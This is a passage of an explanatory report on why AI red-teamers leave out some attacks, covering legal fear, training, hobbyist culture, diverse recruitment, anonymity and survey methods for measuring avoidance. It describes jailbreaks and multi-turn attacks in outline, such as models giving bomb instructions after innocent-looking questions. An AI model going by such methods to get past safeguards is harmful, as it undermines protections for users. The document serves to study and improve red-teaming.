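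A lawsuit was less likely but harder to rule out. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and companies had already used it against security researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them to sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking in response to the newspaper's copyright lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues admit that applying these laws to attacks on AI models is complicated. Researchers who avoided such attacks may have overestimated the legal risk, but a lawyer couldn't have promised them that there was none.

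These fears seem to affect what people test. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may choose milder prompt attacks over more dangerous ones, or test text instead of more provocative images. Many wait to see what others can test without being punished and then copy them, which would tend to keep everyone within the same few categories. Fear can also influence which model they choose. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test on their own computers without risking an account.

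This is among the most direct testimony that fear of penalties changes which attacks people try, but it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for a policy change. The authors didn't count attacks by category. They note that their sample excludes anyone too worried to do the research, so it may understate the problem.

### What a safe harbour would and wouldn't protect

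Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise good-faith researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue them and would treat their research as authorised. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeals process for anyone it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems, and report weaknesses promptly. They would also have to keep the details secret for an agreed period after reporting, usually 90 days, and for as long as publishing them would break the law.

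Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. They didn't cover getting a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear exactly what this covered. Companies can change these policies, so testers should check the current version before relying on it.

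One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which the company or a court could examine afterwards, and that anything illegal would stay illegal. This answers the objection well, but the testers most likely to hold back are also those who most need reassurance beforehand. When deciding whether to type a shocking request, they would still have to guess whether a stranger will later judge it to have been made in good faith.

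Under the proposal's other option, universities, government bodies or non-profits would approve researchers in advance and give them access through keys that companies can trace to the organisation. This would remove much of the uncertainty and make it harder for companies to favour researchers they are friendly with. But the organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, so it would have its own reasons to discourage alarming tests. The tester would also have a new audience, because someone at the university might ask to see the plan before the first attack.

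## Recruitment and professional training

Testers' training influences which attacks they try, even when they have nothing to fear from the law or their manager. Suppose a team of security engineers never checks whether a chatbot gives cruel advice to a grieving widow. They may be embarrassed to play the widow in front of colleagues, which would be self-censorship, or the case may never have occurred to them, which would be a blind spot. They may also have considered it and decided that it was unimportant or wasn't proper security work.

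Fear isn't what holds back an engineer with this last attitude, so working under a false name wouldn't change what they try. A list of neglected topics wouldn't help much either, because the engineer already knows about the topic and doesn't respect it. The distinction can blur, though. An engineer who privately thinks the widow is worth testing but expects the rest of the team to sneer is self-censoring.

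### Computer scientists who build attack datasets

Many tests reuse existing collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so a category missing from a popular collection can be missing from every test that uses it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse such collections. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited people in order of how often others had downloaded or cited their work. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews mostly describe academic research.

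Twenty of the 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search problem. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the task is to efficiently find the ones that work. Several of these researchers cared a lot about coverage, by which they meant coverage of possible prompts. A dataset can include a wide range of wordings and still neglect whole kinds of harm. The other two participants treated red-teaming as detecting inappropriate content, a familiar task in language processing.

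Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to the participants' training. That is plausible, but training evidently doesn't determine how someone sees the task, since 14 of the 22 participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing and only two took the content-detection view.

Nineteen participants used single-message attacks, which leaves out attacks that hide their purpose over a longer conversation. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may explain it after several innocent-looking questions, and research the paper cites found some models 71% more vulnerable after five turns. Both participants who took the content-detection view studied longer conversations, compared with one of the 20 who saw a search problem. But one of the two content-detection participants was looking for chatbots that contradict themselves, which usually takes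 more than one answer.

Single messages are probably just more convenient, because software can easily rerun and score them. Nothing in the interviews suggests that long conversations embarrassed anyone. IMDA, the government agency that ran Singapore's challenge on cultural bias, was open about a similar practical motive. It wanted to turn the results into single-turn tests, so it gave three points for a success with one prompt, one point for a success with three and nothing for longer exchanges.

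None of the 22 had worked with specialists outside computer science on red-teaming, although some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional, and that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are. This supports the blind-spot explanation, but it also shows that someone can know roughly what expertise they lack without being able to supply it.

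The same researcher gave the clearest example of someone seeing some attacks as poor work. He didn't much like rewriting prompts because, with his background in machine learning, he felt that the work "does not contribute much in terms of technology". He preferred improving how models are trained. He objected to a method, so his dislike would affect coverage only if some categories need patient rewriting by hand. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect his preference to the value that the machine learning field places on efficiency and novelty.

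Other participants made judgements about the harms themselves. A PhD student in the US filled most of his dataset with requests for illegal advice, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. A research scientist in Israel said his team had collected social stigmas by asking people and reading papers. The team then kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the US.

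The researchers had considered what they left out, so these omissions weren't blind spots. Neither man mentioned fear or discomfort, so the simplest explanation is that they judged the omitted items less important or relevant. But a stigma could also fail to look "reasonable" because nobody wanted to write about it. If the Israeli team kept its longer list, it has a record of discarded ideas, which most red teams lack, and someone else could check what it dropped.

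People who reuse a dataset can inherit its gaps. Some participants chose a dataset because little else was available, or because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. Adding a neglected category makes that comparison harder, which gives researchers a professional reason not to add it. One participant found that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of the same ones.

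The interviews offer little evidence that interviewees avoided topics. The closest example is a PhD student whose lab lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged its research, but the student didn't describe dropping any topic as a result. The study excluded datasets about security exploits and code, so the absence of these topics is purely a result of the sampling, unlike the absence of malicious-code requests in Anthropic's crowdworker data.

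Testers inside companies seem to have similar knowledge gaps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research indicating that most employees who do this work have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Traditional security training leaves a different gap. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), ordinary software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check what a user has typed, while an AI failure may come from particular data whose effect appears only much later. A specialist trained to look for isolated mistakes could easily miss that kind of failure.

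### Hobbyists who attack for fun

People who attack chatbots in their spare time have more varied jobs, but many prefer the same kinds of attack. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included professors, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

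Most of the red teamers were driven mainly by curiosity and fun, though many also worried about harm. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another tried and failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters, but was delighted with a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged. Some played games with known goals, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine, a suggestion of cannibalism or instructions for raising the dead.

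Status among peers mattered too. Many participants mentioned the credit they got for adding something to the discussion or for attracting attention on social media. About 100,000 people saw one participant's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. An audience like this rewards whatever is surprising and makes sense in a screenshot. A more serious failure, such as giving women slightly worse pension advice, probably wouldn't go viral.

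Several participants doubted that offensive language was among the most harmful things a model could produce. One said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." Another accepted that offensive language matters for a company's customer service but was less convinced that it matters theoretically. The harms participants mentioned most were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into systems that rely on ordinary language.

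If a company hired these sceptics and they rarely tried to elicit hate speech, it would more likely be because they found the topic dull or unimportant than because they were embarrassed. But Inie and colleagues didn't count attacks, and other participants did regard toxic language and bias as risks worth exposing.

Hobbyists can still worry about their image. One participant talked about subjugating AI agents in an interview, then asked the researchers not to put a name on "that data point". The request concerned a remark and not an attack, so it shows only that someone in a fairly uninhibited community cared how they came across. Only one participant reported negative feedback on a post, from a person who objected to publicising ways around a model's safeguards.

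The study can't show how common self-censorship is among hobbyists, because the researchers started with the people who posted most about their attacks. Anyone too embarrassed to post was unlikely to be in the sample. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. Inie and colleagues suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology, as earlier studies found. Women may also have been attacking chatbots without posting about it.

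The hobbyists borrowed freely from one another. Such borrowing spreads good tricks but can also narrow what people try. One hobbyist compared the community to improvised theatre, in which people "mess around with the same idea over and over". Professional teams also copied the hobbyists. A member of one team said it had started building its tools for language models by doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

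These hobbyists enjoyed and admired rewriting prompts, which the researcher in Singapore considered a minor contribution. A team of both hobbyists and computer scientists might therefore neglect fewer attacks than a team of either alone, provided that the computer scientists don't set the standard for what counts as good work.

### Whether members of a targeted group find more

Advocates of diverse recruitment often claim that it finds more failures. *Reality Check* (2025), for example, argues that members of the public may find failures that experts don't anticipate, especially across cultures and languages. People from different backgrounds might try different attacks, write more effective ones or recognise failures that others overlook.

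Weidinger and colleagues tested the last two possibilities in STAR, their exercise at Google DeepMind. They told testers to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group wrote half of the attacks, and outsiders wrote the rest. Other participants then judged whether the model had broken the rule against such content. Most of these judges belonged to the targeted group, and the rest were outsiders included for comparison.

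| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judged the stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Own attacks broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Own attacks broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(The paper gives inconsistent figures for outsiders' judgements on the two rules combined, ranging from 30% to 39%, so the separate figures are safer.)

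Members of the targeted group recognised more hate speech than outsiders did, but there is no reliable evidence that they wrote better attacks. They were slightly worse at breaking the assigned rule and somewhat better at breaking any rule. Either difference could be due to chance, though a modest advantage is still possible.

Members more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the tester made an offensive remark and the model didn't challenge it. Only 17% of the conversations had both member and outsider judges, so part of the difference could come from the conversations themselves.

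A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that people targeted by abuse have relevant experience of it and that their judgement is more legitimate. Suppose they are right and outsiders miss 9 of every 50 hate-speech failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, leaving all the judging to outsiders would lower the chance of recording at least one failure from 92% to 87%, a much smaller loss than the drop to 22% when testers avoid the category.

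Diverse recruitment could matter most if it changes what people attempt. STAR can't show whether it does, because testers were randomly assigned a target group and a rule to break, and chose only the topic of conversation. The Korean study of people who faced a stereotype about regional universities can't show it either, because all the participants worked on that stereotype and the study included no outsiders for comparison.

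*PersonaTeaming* (2026) had software write attacks as different characters. Successful prompts from a political strategist relied on words such as "spin" and "charismatic", while those from a stay-at-home mother used "homemade" and "prohibition era". The attacks clearly differed, but the software's portrayal of a stay-at-home mother may be based more on stereotypes than on real mothers, so the simulation only hints at how real people's attacks would differ.

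If only members of a group may write or judge attacks on it, coverage of that group also depends on how many of them sign up. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they had planned, and they got fewer attacks on these groups than they needed for an even spread. Using outsiders to write some of the attacks seems sensible, given that they were about as successful as group members.

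### How nine countries chose their priorities

Singapore's challenge is better evidence of which categories people choose, because the testers helped select them. In October 2024, two weeks before the in-person event, IMDA held online workshops for experts from nine Asian countries. IMDA gave them nine categories of bias, adapted from an American benchmark, and asked for at least ten examples in English and their own languages. After an open discussion, the experts voted on the categories of greatest concern in their countries, and IMDA recorded the top three for each country.

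| Category | Countries that put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Gender | 5 |
| Socio-economic status | 5 |
| Geography | 5 |
| Religion | 4 |
| Race or ethnicity | 3 |
| National identity | 2 |
| Age | 1 |
| Caste (added by India) | 1 |
| Physical appearance (added by South Korea) | 1 |
| Sexual orientation | 0 |
| Disability | 0 |

India and South Korea each used one of their three choices on a category that wasn't on the list. Vietnam's experts chose age, but were concerned about bias against the young, whereas Western discussions usually focus on bias against the old. This is good evidence that local experts can identify biases that a list written elsewhere misses, though it isn't a controlled comparison. A well-read foreigner would surely have thought of caste in India, but perhaps not of South Korean attitudes to people who wear glasses.

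The zeros for sexual orientation and disability are harder to explain. Both categories were on the list and participants discussed related examples, so these weren't simply overlooked. Indonesia's experts described their society as relatively conservative about sexual orientation and mentioned a perceived association between gay people and AIDS. Thailand's experts gave a local term for transgender or effeminate men. South Korea's experts raised negative attitudes to people who use wheelchairs or hearing aids, but classified them under physical appearance.

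The limit of three could produce both zeros even without any reticence. If all nine countries considered disability their fourth most serious problem, it would get no votes. But the limit doesn't explain why these two categories in particular got none. If the countries had chosen at random from the list, excluding the two added categories, any given category would have had only about a 4% chance of getting no votes. The choices weren't random, though, and neighbouring societies have similar concerns, so several countries may well have ranked the same categories low.

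The experts may also have been reticent, particularly about sexual orientation, because they were choosing their country's priorities in front of compatriots, for an event run by a foreign government. Someone might mention a prejudice as an example but be unwilling to name it as one of the nation's three worst. Yet the examples from Indonesia and Thailand show that the subject wasn't taboo, and there is no direct evidence that anyone held back a vote, so the limit of three choices is the safer explanation. A full ranking of the categories would have helped, because it would have distinguished a category that came fourth everywhere from one that came last.

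Whatever the cause, the vote affected what people tested. Neither disability nor sexual orientation became one of the challenge's main categories. Testers could focus on either through an open option in the category for country-specific problems, but that whole category received only 9% of the in-person submissions. They could also combine either with a main category. For example, the instructions suggested telling a model that an office lacked the facilities for a disabled job applicant, so the organisers weren't avoiding the subject of disability.

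STAR didn't assign attacks on people for their sexual orientation or disability either. Weidinger and colleagues explain that they wanted to include these characteristics, along with age and religion, but worried that more complex combinations would overload the testers. Without that explanation, readers could easily mistake the gap for squeamishness.

### What developers disclose about their testers

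Readers need to know who was on a red team to judge whether it was likely to have blind spots, but published descriptions of testers often lack detail. In their 2026 review of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that stated requirements for expertise ranged from none to a professional licence.

Weidinger and colleagues note that very few red-teaming reports give the demographics of the people who judge the results. In earlier studies that described their testers, including Anthropic's early exercise, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women.

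STAR describes its participants in unusual detail. All 313 lived in the United States. About 56% were women and 30% men, while 55% were white, 24% Black, 13% Hispanic or Latino and 7% Asian. Only 4% gave their age as 55 or over. More than two-fifths reported at least one disability or health condition, including anxiety and depression, and roughly a tenth gave no demographic information. These figures combine the 225 people who wrote attacks with those who only judged them, so the make-up of the attacking team may have differed.

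The demographic tables cover ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion, but not occupation or education. According to the paper, medical professionals and fact-checkers judged attacks in their own fields. But readers can't tell whether the people who wrote the attacks included many nurses, lawyers or programmers, so they can't guess what the writers' training might have led them to miss.

Job descriptions can also be too broad to show how much testers know about AI. IMDA describes its in-person testers as primarily experts on culture and language, not on AI. According to the University of Tokyo, Japan's six members came from institutions including a research centre for large language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. These members may well be linguists or sociologists, but they probably know more about AI than IMDA's description suggests.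 At the end of the event, testers said that future challenges should invite students and volunteers from many disciplines, who would have more time for careful work.

More detail can conflict with testers' privacy. Singapore's organisers printed everyone's name, which lets readers look up their backgrounds but could make some testers more cautious. Inie and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for their interviews: they published participants' job titles and some of their employers in separate lists, unlinked to individuals, because the combination would have identified people.

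Developers could do the same for their outside testers, and also report the testers' languages and how they recruited them. Publishing the number of attempts in each category by profession would be even more useful, at least for large teams. If the security engineers made 400 attempts and only two involved hate speech, readers would know that this group had barely tested it. The engineers would still have to explain whether they had avoided the topic, overlooked it or thought it was somebody else's job.

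## Whether anonymity would help, and how to test it

If testers hold back because of who might read the log, an obvious remedy is to hide who wrote each attack. People use "anonymous" for three different arrangements. Under strict anonymity, nobody, including the organiser, can link an attack to a named person. Under confidentiality, the organiser can make the link but promises not to reveal it. Under pseudonymity, each tester keeps one invented name, so readers can tell which attacks came from the same person but not who that person is.

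Exercises that sound anonymous have often used a weaker arrangement. STAR promised not to attribute testers' words to them, but it also compared their attacks by demographic group, which requires some link between each attack and the tester's demographics. The tester numbers in Anthropic's published data and the usernames at DEF CON work like pseudonyms.

### Hiding the tester from whom

A tester can have four audiences: teammates, the organiser (often the tester's own employer), the company that developed the model, and the public. Hiding the tester's name from one of them may not hide it from the others. If the organiser deletes the names before publishing a log, the public can't tell who wrote what, but the tester's manager may already have read the log with the names in it.

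In a small team, deleting names may not hide who wrote what. Hayne and Rice (1997), in *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, questioned the assumption that comments without names are socially as well as technically anonymous. They studied how accurately people in seven groups that had long worked together could guess who had written each comment. Red-team logs contain many similar clues to authorship, such as language: if only one member of the team writes Bengali, the others know who wrote the Bengali attacks.

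Testers are more likely to believe they are anonymous if they draw their login codes from a hat, because they can see that nobody is writing down who took which code. If they sign in through a company account, a promise that nobody will look up their names won't reassure them.

If a tester keeps the same pseudonym, anyone who identifies them from one attack can attribute all their attacks to them. Giving testers a new code for each session limits the exposure to one session's attacks. But the organiser then can't tell whether one person made half of the attempts, which matters a lot when judging coverage.

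### Which reasons for holding back it could remove

The table matches the reasons for leaving out an attack with the weakest arrangement that might remove them.

| Reason for leaving out an attack | Least secrecy that might be enough |
|---|---|
| Embarrassment in front of teammates | Pseudonyms in the shared log, if the team is too large for guessing |
| Fear of the tester's own manager | Confidentiality, if someone outside the chain of command holds the names |
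| Fear of strangers reading a published log | Confidentiality |
| Fear that whoever holds the names will leak them | Anonymity |
| Fear of losing an account | None, because a company can close an account without knowing whose it is |
| Fear that the developer will drop the tester's organisation | None, because the developer knows which organisation did the testing |
| Fear of breaking the law | None, because an illegal attack is still illegal |
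| Guilt or distress | None, because the tester still has to write the attack |
| Ignorance, lack of skill, or a low opinion of the category | None |

Testers need strict anonymity only when they don't trust the person who holds their names. Pseudonyms or confidentiality should be enough for the other fears that secrecy can relieve, and they are much easier to combine with pay and support.

Anonymity also can't protect testers from pressure on the whole team. The boss who hinted to one of the Chinese testers that the defenders should win was addressing everyone, and the testers would have known about the hint even if they had worked anonymously.

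Hiding names could also reduce some kinds of attack. A tester who wants applause for an outrageous jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) gets less of it when a random code replaces their name. If an encouraging audience has drawn testers towards spectacular attacks, anonymity might lead some back to looking for dull but common failures. It might equally make testers lose interest and leave.

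### Anonymous brainstorming

In the late 1980s, researchers began testing anonymity in computer-supported meetings. Participants typed ideas at their own terminals, and the software shared them with the group, with or without names. Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, describe the hope that anonymity would reduce people's fear of disapproval and evaluation, so they would censor themselves less. They judged the evidence for anonymity's effects inconclusive.

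*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (1990), by Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, reports one of the best-known experiments. They planted a confederate in each group who typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the largest number of original solutions, and identified groups with a supportive one produced the fewest. The average quality and rarity of the solutions didn't differ. The result is still good for coverage, because a group that produces more ideas of the same average rarity ends up with more rare ideas in total.

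The least productive groups were the most satisfied and rated themselves the most effective. A red-team organiser who chooses between two ways of working by asking testers which they preferred could therefore end up with the less productive one.

In another experiment the same year, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found that anonymous group members commented more, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to build on other people's ideas (*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*). Building on a colleague's partly successful attack is a large part of red-teaming, so anonymity may have a benefit that organisers overlook when they focus on embarrassment.

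Postmes and Lea found only weak support for these promising early results when they combined 12 studies, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups, in *Social processes and group decision making* (2000). They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with anonymity | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | No |
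| Quality of decisions | 8 | −0.02 | No |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | No |
| Participants' rating of effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 | Doubtful, with so few studies |
| Total comments | 9 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | Yes, but the studies varied widely |

A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, the mirror or camera cut students' output by about 1.3 standard deviations. If both figures are roughly right, removing names from ideas restores only a fraction of the output lost to having an audience.

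The large effect on critical remarks may be more relevant to red teams, because telling engineers that their product has a serious flaw is closer to criticising a colleague's idea than to proposing one's own. Anonymity might therefore help red teamers report unwelcome findings more than it helps them invent attacks, although nobody has tested this on a red team.

The meta-analysis could understate the benefit for two reasons. First, most of the studies hid people only from the other members of their group. Only two varied whether the experimenters could identify participants, by recording their telephone numbers and personal details, so the results show little about hiding testers from an organiser. Second, the groups were formed for the study and usually met for no more than 40 minutes, so a member who said something shocking had no reputation at work to lose.

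One of the 12 studies casts doubt on pseudonyms. It compared groups whose ideas were labelled with a terminal number against groups whose ideas had no label, and the unlabelled groups had the largest advantage in original solutions of any study. Postmes and Lea suggest that the effect may depend on whether readers can tell the sources apart. If so, even a meaningless number inhibits people, and a lasting pseudonym would too. But the result was nearly an outlier, so it would be unwise to reject pseudonyms because of it.

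Postmes and Lea also discuss an earlier meta-analysis of 60 studies, which found no evidence that people generally abandon social norms when they are anonymous. In some cases, anonymity strengthened the group's influence. A security engineer who shares the team's view that testing for hate speech isn't proper security work may still hold that view after being given a random login code.

In *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) ran three survey studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to admit to more embarrassing things, but it consistently made their answers less accurate, seemingly because they took less care when they weren't accountable. Anonymous red teamers might also take less care, so a rise in shocking prompts could come from candour or from people typing the first obscenity that occurs to them.

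### Pseudonyms in bug bounties and attack competitions

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, have long accommodated people who don't want to use their real names. HackerOne, a large platform that runs bounties for other organisations, recommends in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* that people who want to stay anonymous submit under a pseudonym. But the platforms increasingly want to know who is behind a pseudonym.

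According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, hackers must now prove their identity before submitting to a paid programme, and must renew the check every year. Unverified hackers can still submit to programmes that don't pay for reports. The companies receiving the reports can't see a hacker's verification status, and hackers get a forwarding address that hides their real email. A hacker can therefore stay anonymous to the company even though the platform knows who they are.

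Its competitor Bugcrowd introduced a similar rule in May 2026, saying it wanted "accountability, not anonymity at scale". Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* explains that new or constantly changing accounts had been sending large numbers of poor reports. Hackers there must now upload an official document and take a live selfie.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty scheme specifically for AI, pays between $500 and $15,000 for flaws in widely used models, including ways around their safeguards. It lets researchers stay anonymous in public, but they must register with a name and send photo ID to receive payment. On the leaderboard in 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a contributor listed as "Anonymous" ranks fifth for both the quality and the quantity of submissions, with 43 submissions. This shows that a researcher can sustain their effort while publicly anonymous, though one entry can't show that anonymity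 improves anyone's work.

The security company Gray Swan ran a small attack competition at DEF CON in 2025. Entrants needed only a registered account, limited to one per person, and winners appeared on a public leaderboard. The company paid the $250 prizes through Stripe, a payment firm, which presumably learned the winners' names. In a larger contest, Gray Swan offered the ten most successful entrants fast-tracked job interviews with itself and with the UK's AI Security Institute, which they could accept only by identifying themselves to the interviewers.

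These schemes are good evidence that organisers can run pseudonymous testing, but not that it widens the range of attacks people try, because none of them compares attacks made under real and invented names. The rules about what earns money probably affect that range more than pseudonyms do. For example, OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and won't pay for prompts that merely make a model use rude language, and a pseudonym doesn't give anyone a reason to send attacks that the organiser has ruled out.

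### What anonymity costs

Careless work is the drawback that bounty platforms complain about most. One defence is to judge people by their record. The Node.js project, which maintains widely used programming software, began requiring a minimum HackerOne score after a surge of poor reports, and later stopped accepting reports through the platform from newcomers with no score. To build such a record, an anonymous tester would need to keep the same pseudonym rather than use a new code each time.

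This is less of a risk for a company that recruits 30 testers and pays them for an afternoon. It doesn't attract many strangers hoping for a bounty, and it can check the quality of each session without knowing who worked in it. How testers are paid may matter more than whether they are identified, because paying by the hour instead of per set of conversations removes much of the incentive to mass-produce attacks while keeping testers anonymous.

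Paying testers makes strict anonymity difficult because tax law may require the payer to know the recipient. HackerOne's *Tax Forms* requires the name on a hacker's tax form to match their verified identity. An organiser can still keep pay records separate from the logs. After a session, each tester could exchange an identical paper voucher for payment at a finance office that never sees the attacks. The office would know who took part, but neither it nor the organiser could link a person to a prompt.

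The risk to testers' welfare is harder to avoid. Anthropic asked the people who reviewed its attack transcripts how they felt, and Ganguli and colleagues received 49 de-identified responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers gave reassuringly low average ratings of 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed". But a low average can hide one person in serious distress, and researchers can't help that person without knowing who it is. In the South Korean study of stereotypes, the researchers knew who had given which answers, so they could recommend follow-up support to five participants. An anonymous exercise needs a counsellor whom testers can contact without going through the organiser, and even then testers will get help only if they ask for it.

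Anonymity also makes it harder to stop people from misusing their access. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, but applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those requirements seem right, because someone who gets an unreleased model to give usable advice on making a pathogen has learned something dangerous, whatever their reason for asking. Embarrassment is probably a bigger obstacle when testing for racist jokes or sexual content, where a tester learns little that could hurt anyone. An organiser can let testers stay anonymous for those categories and require vetted, named experts for the dangerous ones.

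Finally, anonymity removes data that could help explain gaps in coverage. In Anthropic's exercise, 115 of the 324 crowdworkers filled in a demographic survey, but Ganguli and colleagues had collected the data anonymously, so they couldn't examine whether people from different backgrounds chose different attacks. The attacks had tester numbers, but the survey answers weren't linked to them. If they had been, researchers could have checked whether women avoided sexual topics more than men, or whether older testers stuck to milder topics.

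Putting the tester's number on the survey would have solved that problem, but it could have made some testers identifiable. Only one respondent was non-binary and only three were Asian, so anyone who knew those people had taken part could have picked out their attacks. A reasonable compromise is to link broad answers, such as an age band, to the log, and to drop any combination that fewer than, say, ten testers share. That won't work for a team of eight, so the organiser has to choose between keeping testers anonymous and analysing attacks by background.

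### Asking what testers avoided

Testers may be as reluctant to admit that they avoided an attack as they were to type it. Survey researchers have developed indirect questions for this situation, which let them estimate how many people did something without revealing who did.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed one such method, randomised response, in 1965. To use it on a red team, the organiser could give each tester ten numbered cards and ask them to draw one without showing it to anybody. Cards 1 to 7 refer to the statement "I avoided a category that I could have tested", and cards 8 to 10 refer to "I did not avoid a category that I could have tested". The tester answers yes if the statement is true and no if it's false. The organiser hears the answer but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

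Let π be the true share of testers who avoided a category, and p the probability of drawing the direct statement (here 0.7). Testers who avoided a category say yes when they draw the direct statement, and the others say yes when they draw its opposite. The expected share of yes answers, λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If 42% of testers say yes, the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 30%. The method fails when p is 0.5, because the answers then carry no information.

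The protection is only partial. If 30% of testers avoided a category, a tester who answers "yes" has a 50% chance of being one of them, and a tester who answers "no" has about a 16% chance. A nervous tester might notice that "no" is the safer answer. Moving p closer to 0.5 would protect testers better but make the estimate less precise.

Randomised response gives an imprecise estimate. The standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / (2p − 1), where n is the number of testers. With 200 testers, this is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 30% runs from roughly 13% to 47%. If everyone answered honestly, a direct question to the same 200 people would have a standard error of about 3 points. Randomised response would need 1,450 testers to match that. With a team of 20, its standard error is 28 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

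Worse, people may not follow the instructions. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried the technique in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults. Respondents were unable or unwilling to use it properly, and the researchers questioned whether it had ever worked as intended.

Even a small share of testers ignoring the instructions can badly distort the estimate. Suppose that 30% of testers avoided a category, but a fifth of all testers say no whatever card they draw. The share of yes answers falls from 42% to about 34%, and the formula then gives an estimate of 9%, so an organiser would wrongly conclude that avoidance was rare.

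A list experiment, the method behind Blair and colleagues' figures, is easier for respondents because they only have to count. The organiser randomly splits the testers into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reused a prompt I had found online", and says how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I left out an attack because of what people might think". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of testers left out an attack for that reason. Hardly anyone should find the harmless statements all true or all false. For example, a tester who answers "five" reveals that they left out an attack.

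There is some evidence that lists help. Holbrook and Krosnick's *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* describes a national telephone survey in which fewer people claimed to have voted when they answered through a list than when they answered directly. But if the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1, a list test with 200 testers has a standard error of 14 percentage points, even larger than with randomised response.

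Unlike pollsters, red-team organisers can check the method against the log. They could use the same cards to ask whether testers made any attempt involving fraud, and compare the estimate with the share of testers who did. If the two figures differ widely, the answers about avoidance don't deserve much trust either.

Both methods work best in large exercises such as public competitions. Even there, they detect only what testers know they avoided, and each question yields a single percentage for the whole group. To learn which categories testers skipped, an organiser has to ask about each one separately, and each estimate will be just as noisy.

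### An experiment on observed and private testing

Running the missing experiment would be more informative. It would vary who is watching the red teamers and count the attacks they try. It requires no new technology and resembles exercises companies already run.

The organiser would randomly assign each tester to work either observed or in private, and to choose their own topics or receive assigned ones. That makes four groups:

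| | Free topics | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Named log, own choice | Named log, set categories |
| Private | Unlinkable log, own choice | Unlinkable log, set categories |

All four groups would attack the same version of the same model, with the same hourly pay, the same time limit and equally quiet rooms. Observed testers would learn beforehand that a manager and two fellow testers will read their attacks, with names attached, and discuss them the next day. That discussion should actually happen. Private testers would draw a login code from a hat and collect their pay with a voucher. Afterwards, all testers should say who they think could identify them, because the comparison fails if the private testers don't believe they're anonymous.

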